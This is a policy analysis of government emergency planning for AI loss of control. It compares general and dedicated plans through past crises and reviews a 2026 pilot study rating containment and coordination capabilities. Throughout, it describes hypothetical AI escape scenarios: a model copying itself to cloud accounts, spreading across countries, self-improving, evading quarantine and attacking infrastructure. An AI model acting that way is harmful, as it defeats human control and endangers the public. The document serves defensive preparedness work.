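Britain combines a general emergency system with a national test of capabilities. Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office official, describes in the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) how British planning moved from civil defence towards an all-hazards approach around the end of the Cold War. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) sets out how the test works. For each serious risk, a government department estimates the impact and the likelihood over the next two to five years, and describes a reasonable worst case, the worst version that is still plausible.

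In the National Capabilities Assessment, officials check how well prepared the government is for these worst cases. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged it, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office refers to "systemic findings" without listing them. A separate assessment of local preparedness has covered areas including evacuation, cyber incidents, telecoms and floods, and has helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

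Because this test relies on the government's list of risks, it can miss an emergency that the list leaves out. Mengesha and colleagues note that the government excludes risks it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years, and that it treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a gradual pressure on society, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. A listed scenario can also be too narrow, as the government found with its influenza-based pandemic scenario, which it widened after COVID-19. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its methods, including whether to consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to make changes from 2027.

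### Choosing without probabilities

Researchers use the term deep uncertainty for cases like AI loss of control, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on what could happen. Mengesha and colleagues point to methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, which have influenced Dutch flood protection and bank supervision. Planners using these methods look for a plan that works acceptably in many futures, rather than the best plan for one. They then watch for agreed warning signs and adjust the plan if they appear.

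One such method is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed. Analysts test a proposed plan in many possible futures, usually with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. People who disagree about how likely each future is can still work together if they agree on which futures to test and what counts as failure.

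Suppose a government can afford only one of three emergency teams. The invented scores below, from 0 to 100, show how well each team would handle three possible emergencies.

| Team | Criminals attack hospital computers | An AI copies itself to one cloud provider | An AI spreads through several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| AI tracing and shutdown | 30 | 85 | 60 |
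| Mixed | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Officials think the criminal attack is the most likely emergency, and the cyber-defence team is the best choice for it. But that team is almost useless if an AI spreads through several countries. The mixed team never does badly, though it is not the best in any emergency. One way to compare the teams is by regret, the gap between a team's score and the best score any team achieves in the same emergency. The mixed team is the most robust choice by this measure, because its largest regret is 20 (90 minus 70), compared with 55 (60 minus 5) for the cyber-defence team and 60 (90 minus 30) for the tracing team.

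Reliable probabilities could still change the decision. If the two AI emergencies are equally likely, the cyber-defence team has the highest average score whenever the chance of the criminal attack is above about 65%. If every expert put that chance at 90%, the cyber-defence team would have a good case. But if half of them said 50% and the other half 90%, the averages would not be enough to decide, and the mixed team would be easier to defend. The decision also depends on which emergencies are in the table. Without the two involving AI, the cyber-defence team would be the obvious choice.

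### Objections from defence and elsewhere

In *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015), Colonel Michael Pietrucha called capabilities-based planning "intellectually lazy" because planners no longer had to study a real enemy and the particular problems of fighting it.

Davis had already called the contrast with threat-based planning a red herring. He said nobody seriously proposed spending nearly $400 billion a year on defence against purely abstract threats. He accepted that planners need concrete scenarios but opposed depending on one or two of them. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also attributed the fault of earlier planning more to its point scenarios than to its use of threats.

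*Bad Idea* (2017), from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the dispute largely false and partly blames the poor explanation in the 2001 review. It also argues that events proved Davis right to worry about narrow planning. In the 1990s, the Pentagon prepared for Iraq to attack its neighbours, but in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. This is good evidence that two scenarios were too few, but it does not show that a longer list would have been enough. Davis's own 15 scenarios included an invasion to change a regime, but not the long insurgency that followed in Iraq.

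The method was also hard to put into practice. Pentagon staff used the word "capability" for an objective, for the tasks needed to achieve it and for the unit that would do them. As late as 2007, the department had no official definition of capabilities-based planning. Comparing costs was difficult too, because many assets serve several missions. For example, a Predator drone can both watch a target and attack it, so it is unclear how much of its cost to count towards each mission.

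This vagueness makes it easier for officials to avoid setting priorities or to defend a purchase they already favour. CSIS cites another critic, Sharon Burke, who thought the approach helped to justify big, expensive programmes. Davis would answer that a fixed budget forces officials to make trade-offs. But they still choose the weights in the scorecard, so they can tilt the result towards the purchase they want.

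Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge another problem in their own version of the method. When analysts count every scenario equally, the mix of scenarios implicitly weights the results, even if no one estimates likelihoods. In a simple count across the 15 National Planning Scenarios, terrorism would account for 12. They propose stating in advance how the scenarios should differ, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and including one scenario for each combination of these features. Outsiders can then see and challenge the choices, though a different team would make different ones.

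Scenarios also go out of date. The Homeland Security Council recognised that its fifteen scenarios might need revision, but Mengesha and colleagues say the fixed set still shaped the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They recommend reviewing scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear. For AI, these reviews would have to be frequent, since Anthropic's tests made part of the international report's judgement on self-replication out of date within eight months.

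The Pentagon later returned to planning around named threats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* describes how Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld as defence secretary, planned mostly for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries". In 2018, the department's strategy put competition with China and Russia first. Planning around a named threat makes sense when a government knows a lot about it. Gates was already managing two wars, and analysts can study Chinese ships and missiles. Nobody can yet describe a rogue AI system in such detail, so the Pentagon's shift is weak evidence against using capabilities-based planning for AI.

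If officials took the Cold War shortcut and planned for only one very bad AI escape, they would repeat the mistake that Davis saw in scenarios with huge armies. An AI system spreading through thousands of machines in dozens of countries would test whether governments could coordinate a shutdown, but people would probably notice it quickly. A single hidden copy might be easy to shut down but very hard to find. Officials would therefore need several scenarios whether they were writing a dedicated AI plan or using capabilities-based planning. The two approaches differ mainly in how many scenarios they need and how planners should choose them.

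## How general and specific plans fared in past emergencies

Britain made the kind of plan that Davis warned against. It based its pandemic planning on one detailed scenario, and the pandemic that came was different. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, American officials had rehearsed for almost exactly the disaster that occurred. Before 1 January 2000, they ran a dedicated programme against a computer fault whose date was known. These cases can show how plans fail but not how often, because they are famous cases selected for what they illustrate, with no comparison group of ordinary plans that nobody had reason to investigate.

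### Britain's influenza plan

From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, British officials rated an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes how far this shaped their preparations. The official risk assessment of 2019 had two scenarios for infectious disease, which differed enormously in scale:

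| | Deaths | People ill |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic (scenario) | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Other new disease (scenario) | 200 | 2,000 |
| COVID-19 in the UK (official figures, 2023) | over 225,000 | 22 million |

Officials based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. They had no scenario for a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza, because they thought an influenza pandemic could stand in for all pandemics. Their slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything".

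The planners had considered the possibility of mass death. Their larger mistake was about what a government could do to prevent it. In the 2011 influenza strategy, they assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country, so they planned to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Hallett points out that when people called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

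Yet health officials knew how to stop an outbreak. For rare and dangerous diseases, they routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. But they had planned to do this only for small numbers of people, under a separate programme, so nobody had worked out how to do it for a whole country. Hallett could find no good explanation for this omission.

Mengesha and colleagues attribute the failure instead to British planners not anticipating how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. This explains only part of it. A table in Hallett's report lists infection without symptoms as widespread in earlier influenza pandemics too, so a thorough influenza plan should have allowed for it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in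 blaming a strategy he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it unexamined. But Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with Hancock.

Some of the influenza preparations carried over to COVID-19. Officials used a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, and hospitals drew on protective equipment from the influenza stockpile, although it had no gowns. The 2011 strategy also included advice on hygiene and on staying at home when ill. The preparations did not include mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine at the border or rules for a lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that the government devised the lockdown "in real time". The Treasury had no plan for supporting the economy while most people had to stay at home. The government's COVID-19 spending will probably exceed £376 billion.

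Hallett considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had already killed people in several countries, though she accepted that no country could have been fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said her staff did not have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. But a third scenario would have cost very little compared with what the government later spent.

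Hallett recommended replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios, considering prevention as well as consequences, and checking what the country could actually do. This is close to capabilities-based planning. She also wanted one national strategy for all emergencies that affect the whole country, with a dedicated section on each type. She did not propose giving up specific plans, although one had failed. Some witnesses favoured general preparation more than she did. Christopher Wormald, then the top civil servant in the health department, said the department had relied too much on plans and was now thinking more about flexible capabilities.

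### The British government's response

The UK government has accepted part of this. In its July 2025 update, it said that a single strategy would be "unwieldy", but that officials had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, including thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would take charge. It was also developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to test capabilities against a broader range of scenarios.

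The government kept the arrangement in which one department leads on each risk, although Hallett wanted to abolish it for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government argued that departments know their own sectors, and it gave the Cabinet Office a joint role. Hallett had already complained, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), that ministers gave too little detail about what a greater role for the Cabinet Office would mean. The government's argument is reasonable for a power cut, because the energy department works with the grid operator every day, but weaker for the copied AI model, which no department deals with in its ordinary work.

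In March 2026 the UK government finally replaced its influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which does not assume that the next pandemic will be influenza. It sorts diseases by how they spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, or through carriers such as mosquitoes. The government wants tested response plans for all five routes. The UK Health Security Agency will also build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, according to the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

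This is a compromise between one general plan and a plan for every disease, and it follows Quarantelli's advice to group disasters by how they behave. Planners could group AI escapes similarly, with one procedure for a model confined to a single cloud provider and another for a model that can run on ordinary personal computers. They would not need to guess which company's model would escape, or why.

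### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, FEMA brought more than 250 officials to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an invented storm named Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving storm pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and flooded the city 10 to 20 feet deep. The planners expected only about a third of residents to leave in time, and more than 60,000 people to die.

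Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded about 80% of New Orleans, in places to a similar depth. The scenario was wrong in two important respects. In the exercise, water only poured over the floodwalls, but in Katrina some of them broke. Far more people also got out than the scenario had assumed, perhaps 80 to 90% of the area's population, which helps explain why the death toll was so much lower than in the exercise. The National Hurricane Center's revised count is 1,392 deaths across all the affected states.

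Still, few governments have had a better forecast of a particular disaster, but officials did not finish preparing for it. They and their contractor had a draft plan by January 2005, but FEMA then cancelled several follow-up sessions because it could not find the money for modest travel costs. Workshops on transport and medical care were still going on in July and August. *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House of Representatives committee, concluded that officials had only partly applied the lessons of Pam.

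The parts the planners had worked out proved useful. Rescuers took people from rooftops to collection points on higher ground, as the planners had proposed, and the state opened temporary medical stations it had designed during the exercise. But the planners had not settled how to move people on from the collection points, and survivors waited on motorway overpasses without enough food or water. Buses took about three days to arrive in large numbers at the Superdome, the stadium where thousands were sheltering. A new state plan had made Louisiana's transport department responsible for evacuating people without cars, but its head later admitted to Senate investigators that the department had done nothing to prepare.

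The general federal plan had a similar weakness. Its Catastrophic Incident Annex would have let federal agencies send help before a state asked for it, but the Secretary of Homeland Security never invoked it for Hurricane Katrina, one of the worst disasters in American history. This was partly because officials disagreed about what should trigger the annex. The Secretary's department thought it was meant for disasters without warning, and forecasters had predicted Katrina. A provision for AI loss of control could easily fail in the same way, since nobody has agreed on a threshold for that either.

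### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, such as "65" for 1965. In 2000, such a program might calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 0 minus 65, or treat a new food delivery as a century old. Engineers knew what the fault was and when it would matter, but they did not know how many programs had it.

The United States built a dedicated programme for the Year 2000 computer problem, and in February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council under John Koskinen to coordinate it. Companies were reluctant to discuss their readiness because customers might sue them if a statement turned out to be wrong. In October 1998, Congress therefore passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave companies some legal protection for sharing information. The White House told federal agencies to repair their most important systems by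 March 1999. It also opened a coordination centre, which cost about $50 million, to collect reports from around the world as the date changed. The Commerce Department estimated total American spending on the problem at around $100 billion.

Very little went wrong, and power grids, banks and telephone networks kept working. The Pentagon could not use data from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

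People still disagree about why. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that governments had spent far too much, because countries and small firms that did little also had few serious failures. He thought many systems should have been repaired only when they failed. Defenders of the programme reply that engineers found and corrected real faults in testing, and that latecomers relied less on computers or benefited from software others had already fixed.

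Both arguments can be partly true. Repairing a bank's central records probably prevented serious losses, while checking every office printer probably did not. The total benefit is impossible to measure because nobody left a comparable power grid or banking system unrepaired. The benefit of preventing an AI emergency would be hard to measure for the same reason, and officials might struggle to keep their funding after several quiet years. Hallett describes a related danger in disease surveillance, where repeated false alarms make people cynical about the next warning.

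The government closed the council and its coordination centre in 2000. Some of the programme's backup systems and contingency plans remained, and New York organisations used them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A dedicated programme can therefore help in other kinds of emergency, but only if someone maintains what it built.

### Institutions that existed before the crisis

None of the three cases shows how much a government can put together once an emergency has begun. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19 in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House. They concluded that crises tend to speed up and strengthen existing arrangements, and seldom create any from scratch.

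In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries quickly lent money and guaranteed banks, using staff, data and legal powers they already had. The G20 group of large economies, which also existed before the crisis, became the main forum for coordination. Even the new Financial Stability Board succeeded an earlier body.

WannaCry was a more mixed case. This malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. According to the Chatham House paper, private companies led the first response together with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which was then very new. Much of the information passed through informal contacts. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. By the evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering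 a web address. This worked only because the program checked that address and shut itself down when it got an answer. Planners could not count on finding a similar way to stop an escaped AI model.

During COVID-19, the World Health Organization could not compel governments to cooperate, and they largely acted independently. Wilkinson and colleagues call this response improvised. They think complete improvisation would probably be too slow in an AI crisis, and they want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response before one occurs.

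This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The three crises were chosen to illustrate different kinds of response, and the analysis mainly considers whether each led to lasting international rules, not whether the response limited the damage. The financial crisis is also an unusually favourable case, because central banks had dealt with bank failures for generations. No public body has comparable experience with AI or comparable powers over it. WannaCry does show that a new agency can be useful quickly if it already has technical experts whom companies trust.

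### How closely these cases resemble loss of control

British pandemic planning is the closest match to planning for AI loss of control. Officials knew roughly what kind of threat they faced but not what form it would take. The threat copied itself and crossed borders, and the response had to stop the spread as well as treat the harm. The influenza strategy assumed that nothing could be done about the cause. A government would repeat that assumption if it prepared only for the hospital failures and power cuts that might follow an AI escape.

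The copied model could be harder to stop than COVID-19 in some ways and easier in others. Epidemiologists had a century of pandemics to learn from, and a virus does not look for ways around a quarantine, as a capable AI system might. But the copied model needs computers that somebody owns. If responders could find every copy early enough, they could switch it off completely, which no one could do with COVID-19.

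Katrina is the better guide to what happens after officials have written a good scenario. They could correctly describe how the copied model escapes and still have no one on duty at the cloud providers, no money for exercises and no agreement on who traces the copies. But satellites show a hurricane days before it arrives, and the storm passes regardless of what the authorities do. An escaped AI system might give no warning, and it could keep acting while officials argued over who was in charge.

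The Year 2000 problem is the least like AI loss of control in substance, although it has the most obvious similarities: it involved software in private hands all over the world, and companies had to share embarrassing information. Engineers could find the fault in the code, correct it and test the repair by setting a computer's clock forward. They can't find the line in an AI model that would make it escape, and they have no date to work towards.

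Some of the preparation could still follow the Year 2000 example. Engineers can test whether a cloud provider is able to freeze a suspicious customer's machines within an hour, even at night or at the weekend, and fix any problems they find. A government could set a date by which every large provider must be able to do this.

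## A 2026 pilot study of government capabilities for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot study of how a government could decide which capabilities for AI emergencies are worth funding. A drill in which cloud providers freeze a suspicious account within an hour, for example, is worth paying for if officials would need that ability in many AI emergencies, or in a few very bad ones. The five researchers, working in a summer research programme at Arcadia Impact, applied capabilities-based planning to four kinds of AI crisis, including loss of control. They present the results as a demonstration of the method and do not hold them strongly. But because they rated loss of control on the same scales as other AI emergencies, their study allows comparisons that response plans for loss of control alone, such as RAND's, do not.

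### The case against ranking risks by likelihood

Many governments rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those that score highest. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". In Britain, officials plot risks on a grid with five levels of impact and five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026). They estimate the chance of an attack over the next two years, and of an accident or natural hazard over the next five. AI is not on the grid because the government classes it as a chronic risk, but departments must show how it could make sudden emergencies worse.

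Mengesha and colleagues think this approach fails for AI. Expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can appear abruptly, and systems fail in ways nobody predicted. Even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written, so a capability that works only in that scenario is a poor investment. They also object to the short horizon, which they give as two years for new risks. That objection is weaker under the current rules, since an unintended escape would presumably count as an accident and get a five-year horizon. Mengesha and colleagues add that officials don't need a forecast to work out what they would have to do if the copied model escaped today.

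*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

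The survey's risk scores are too close together to guide spending. The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When the experts each named their three main concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities of catastrophe than the survey, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, partly because they used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. The survey gives governments a reason to prepare for AI catastrophes in general, but little help in deciding whether to prioritize an escaped model or an engineered disease.

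Hand-picked scenarios can make planning too narrow, as critics of the terrorism-heavy American list argued. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords report, the cyber-security professor Tim Watson supported listing specific dangers but warned that optimising for them often damages "general resilience". Mengesha and colleagues see a similar narrowness in earlier work on AI emergencies, which tends to examine one type of crisis in depth and leave out the rest.

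### Scenarios, capabilities and ratings

The pilot covers loss of control, biological threats, cyber threats and power concentration, in which AI helps a few people or organisations gain great power. For each threat, the team chose three yes-or-no features, or axes, on which scenarios could differ. They then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
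|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI concentrated in a few places or hands? | Is the harm tangible? | Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use AI this way? | Is the AI concentrated in a few places or hands? |
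| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the AI concentrated in a few places or hands? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

If the copied model damaged hospital computers from one rented cloud account, it would fit the combination of a concentrated system, tangible harm and no self-improvement. If it first spread to several hundred machines, it would count as diffuse. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team used the most severe one. They graded severity (S) as 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

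Mengesha and colleagues paired functions with targets, such as containing compute, to produce a list of 65 capabilities. They adapted this approach from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the technical tools of AI governance in a similar way. The team kept four of that paper's targets, which are parts of the AI supply chain, and added seven that a government might have to act on in a crisis. They took the functions from a standard guide to computer security incidents and from proposals for responding to AI emergencies.

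They then rated a capability in a scenario on three yes-or-no tests, which they call gates, and two three-point scales:

- **Applicable (A)**: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable (D)**: could a competent government field it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary (N)**: would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?
- **Effectiveness (E)**: how much would it help, from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
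- **Externalities (X)**: how much harm would the measure itself do, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (for example, harm that lasts for years after the measure ends)?

Raters went through each scenario step by step and stopped at the first point where the need existed, a well-meaning government would choose to act, and the measure could reach its target. When judging whether a government could improvise, they allowed it extra time until further delay would make the measure less effective or more harmful. With the copied model, for example, officials might need several days to assemble a tracing team. The team would count as improvisable only if it was ready before the model's spread made tracing less effective.

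### Two decision rules on a small example

A government can use the same ratings to pursue different aims. The no-regret rule looks for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm. The insurance rule looks for capabilities that a government could not do without in a catastrophe. For each capability, the scores are:

no-regret = |{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

insurance = |{s : N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2}|

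The vertical bars mean "the number of", s stands for a scenario and ∧ means "and". The no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which the capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. The insurance score is the number of global or existential catastrophes in which the capability is necessary and at least partly effective.

In the invented example below, each cell gives effectiveness, then externalities, then whether the capability is necessary.

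| Capability | AI copies itself to one provider (S = 1) | Criminals attack hospital computers (S = 1) | AI spreads through several countries (S = 2) | AI attacks food and power supplies worldwide (S = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team | 2, 1, no | 2, 1, no | 2, 1, no | 2, 1, no |
| Public warning | 1, 1, no | 2, 1, no | 2, 2, no | 2, 1, yes |
| Cloud cut-off | 3, 2, yes | not applicable | 3, 3, yes | 2, 3, yes |

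Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team scores 4 because it helps in all four scenarios with little downside. Public warning scores 3 because it makes no noticeable difference in the first scenario. The cloud cut-off scores 1 because it does nothing against the criminals and, in the two catastrophes, does severe harm by shutting down services other people need.

The insurance rule reverses the order. The cloud cut-off scores 2, public warning scores 1, and the crisis team scores 0 because other officials could do its job. This rule ignores the cut-off's side effects, which counted against it before.

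Small changes to a rule can also change the winner. Mengesha and colleagues use a stricter, worst-case version of the insurance rule that counts only existential scenarios (S = 3). Under it, public warning and the cloud cut-off in this example would tie at 1. Another of their rules counts only decisive measures, those with E = 3 and X no higher than 2. Under that rule, the cloud cut-off would win with a score of 1, and the other two would score 0.

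### What the team found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that a competent government could improvise one of them but would need to prepare the other 12, including forms of containment and verification.

They then compared the four threats by what they call the pre-positioning gap. This probably means the share of capability and scenario pairs in which the scenario requires the capability but a government could not improvise it. The gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The four threats required about the same number of capabilities but differed in how many a government could field at short notice. Mengesha and colleagues think existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis.

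In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government missing any one of them would fail, and that one with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). But their conclusion depends on the yes-or-no test of necessity, under which a response meant to save all the hospitals counts as a failure if it saves half of them.

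Biological scenarios had few necessary capabilities, and a power-concentration scenario about winning the race to artificial general intelligence had none. Mengesha and colleagues say that either their list of capabilities was incomplete or the problem was not suited to an emergency response. They also found that scenarios within one threat differed from each other about as much as the threats did. A planner therefore learns more from knowing how far an AI has spread and whether it is improving itself than from knowing only that the emergency is a loss of control.

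Two coordination capabilities led the rankings under almost every decision rule. These were institutional mobilisation, which roughly means getting the responsible bodies to act, and joint international action. The exception was the rule for decisive measures, under which institutional mobilisation passed in only one of the 28 scenarios (.04). Containing deployment, or cutting off an AI system where it is in use, passed in nine (.32), the highest share under that rule.

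Mengesha and colleagues also looked for capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes. They found four: containment of compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. They describe these as needed only in the worst cases, but their other results suggest a broader use. Containing deployment was decisive in nine scenarios, and only seven scenarios counted as existential, so at least two of the nine did not.

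### Problems with the numbers

The total number of scenarios is unclear. Four threats with eight combinations each should give 32, but the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another. The published shares are consistent with a total of 28. The team did not grade the severity of the cyber scenarios, so the results for the worst cases provide little information about cyber threats.

If the 28 scenarios are divided evenly among the threats, each threat has seven scenarios and, with 13 capabilities, 91 ratings. The 24-point difference between loss of control and biological threats would then come from about 22 ratings. These ratings are not independent, because one very fast scenario can make every capability impossible to improvise. The paper does not report how often two raters agreed.

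The pilot's ratings also came from its own authors. Earlier in 2026, the lead author had argued for more attention to coordination. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) called the capacity to coordinate "the most underexplored element of the governance landscape" and proposed a public registry in which companies and agencies would record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. The pilot's finding that coordination comes first could reflect this view. But the other four authors did the ratings, and people outside the team have reached similar conclusions. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants in a simulated AI crisis wanted communication channels, coordinating institutions and agreed thresholds for escalation.

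Several of the decision rules overlap, so some agreement between them would appear whatever the ratings were. For example, any scenario that passes the rule for measures with only low externalities (E ≥ 2 and X = 1) also passes the no-regret rule, and any scenario that passes the worst-case rule also passes a broader rule for capabilities without substitutes. This weakens the suggestion by Mengesha and colleagues that a government can act before deciding which aim matters most if most rules favour the same capabilities. None of the rules uses the deployability test, so a high score shows that a capability would be useful, but not that a government has to prepare it in advance.

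Some of the team's choices may have widened the gap for loss of control. They took the more severe scenario when several fitted, which probably made all four threats look harder to handle. They also used self-improvement as an axis only for loss of control, where it applies to half of the eight combinations. A self-improving AI could leave a government less time to improvise. Self-improvement is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because power concentration had a gap of 57% without that axis. Mengesha and colleagues could check how much it contributes by recalculating the gap for loss of control without the self-improvement scenarios.

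The results also depend on which capabilities the team chose to rate. They drew much of the list from work on AI emergencies, and at least four of the 13 capabilities were forms of containment. If they had started from the ordinary work of hospitals and emergency managers, they would probably have found more capabilities that a government already has. Even if the four forms of containment were counted as one, at least nine of the resulting ten capabilities would be necessary in the most demanding loss-of-control scenario.

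Readers who expect slow AI progress have another reason for caution. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 that the Government Office for Science had described. Every scenario could occur in at least two of these worlds, but the scenarios fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn", in which most of them could not occur.

More raters could correct some of these faults. The full list would produce 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs, too many for one expert to rate, so Mengesha and colleagues propose giving experts overlapping sets of cases and measuring how much they agree. They also tried language models as raters, but want to check those ratings against experts' judgements before relying on them.

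### What the pilot means for each side

The pilot provides some evidence for a dedicated plan. Mengesha and colleagues gave loss of control no extra weight, but responding to it still relied most on capabilities that a government would have to prepare. The British government later took a similar view. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), ministers warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than those governments are designed to handle. They expected to need new expertise and capabilities, and officials at the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond.

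Supporters of all-hazards planning can point to the success of coordination, which every large emergency needs. Mengesha and colleagues recommend improving coordination first, by naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. They expect both steps to cost little, but a government would have to take them before the crisis. The team found only one capability that a government could improvise, so at least one of the two leading forms of coordination must also need preparation.

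The 62% gap does not show that loss of control needs its own plan. Governments also have to prepare hospitals and flood shelters in advance, and they do so within general plans. The gap for biological threats may be smaller largely because many countries already have public health agencies and laboratories. If a government built comparable institutions for AI, its gap for loss of control could shrink too. The team compared AI crises only with one another, so they did not measure whether loss of control needs more special preparation than an earthquake or a nuclear accident.

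The containment results favour special preparation most clearly, though not only for loss of control. The power-concentration scenarios called for the same four forms of containment as the loss-of-control scenarios, and the cyber scenarios called for three of them. A team that could find a running AI system and cut it off might therefore help against a model that had escaped by itself, a group using AI to seize power, or a criminal gang using AI to attack hospitals.

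## Consequences and cause: how much a general plan would cover

A team that can find a running AI system and cut it off deals with the cause of an emergency, while shelters and hospitals deal with its consequences. American officials separated these two jobs in the 1990s, when they were deciding who would be in charge if terrorists used a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Much of the dispute over emergency planning for AI depends on the same distinction, because general plans cover consequences much better than causes.

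### Crisis management and consequence management

In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-39* (1995), a counterterrorism directive later declassified, President Bill Clinton put the FBI in charge of the operational response to an attack inside the United States. He told FEMA to make sure that federal and state plans could deal with the effects on the public. FEMA would support the Department of Justice until the Attorney General handed FEMA the lead.

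FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997) defined the two jobs. Crisis management meant anticipating, preventing or resolving a threat or act of terrorism. The federal government had primary authority for this, and it was mainly police work. Consequence management meant protecting public health and safety, restoring essential government services and providing emergency relief. The states had primary authority for that work, with federal help.

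Suppose the FBI learned that a group had hidden a chemical weapon in a city. Its local office would turn its command post into a joint operations centre. The FBI director could recommend that the Attorney General send a Domestic Emergency Support Team, made up of specialists from several agencies, to advise the FBI commander at the scene. In the same centre, a FEMA representative would coordinate a group that tracked the FBI's work and advised on decisions that might affect the public. If the FBI and FEMA both needed the same aircraft, their senior officials at the centre would settle the matter or ask their superiors to. If the weapon went off without warning, the two agencies would start both jobs at once.

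An article in DomPrep, a publication for emergency planners, later criticised the 1995 directive for implying that one job would follow the other. The 1997 annex had partly dealt with this by allowing both jobs to run at the same time.

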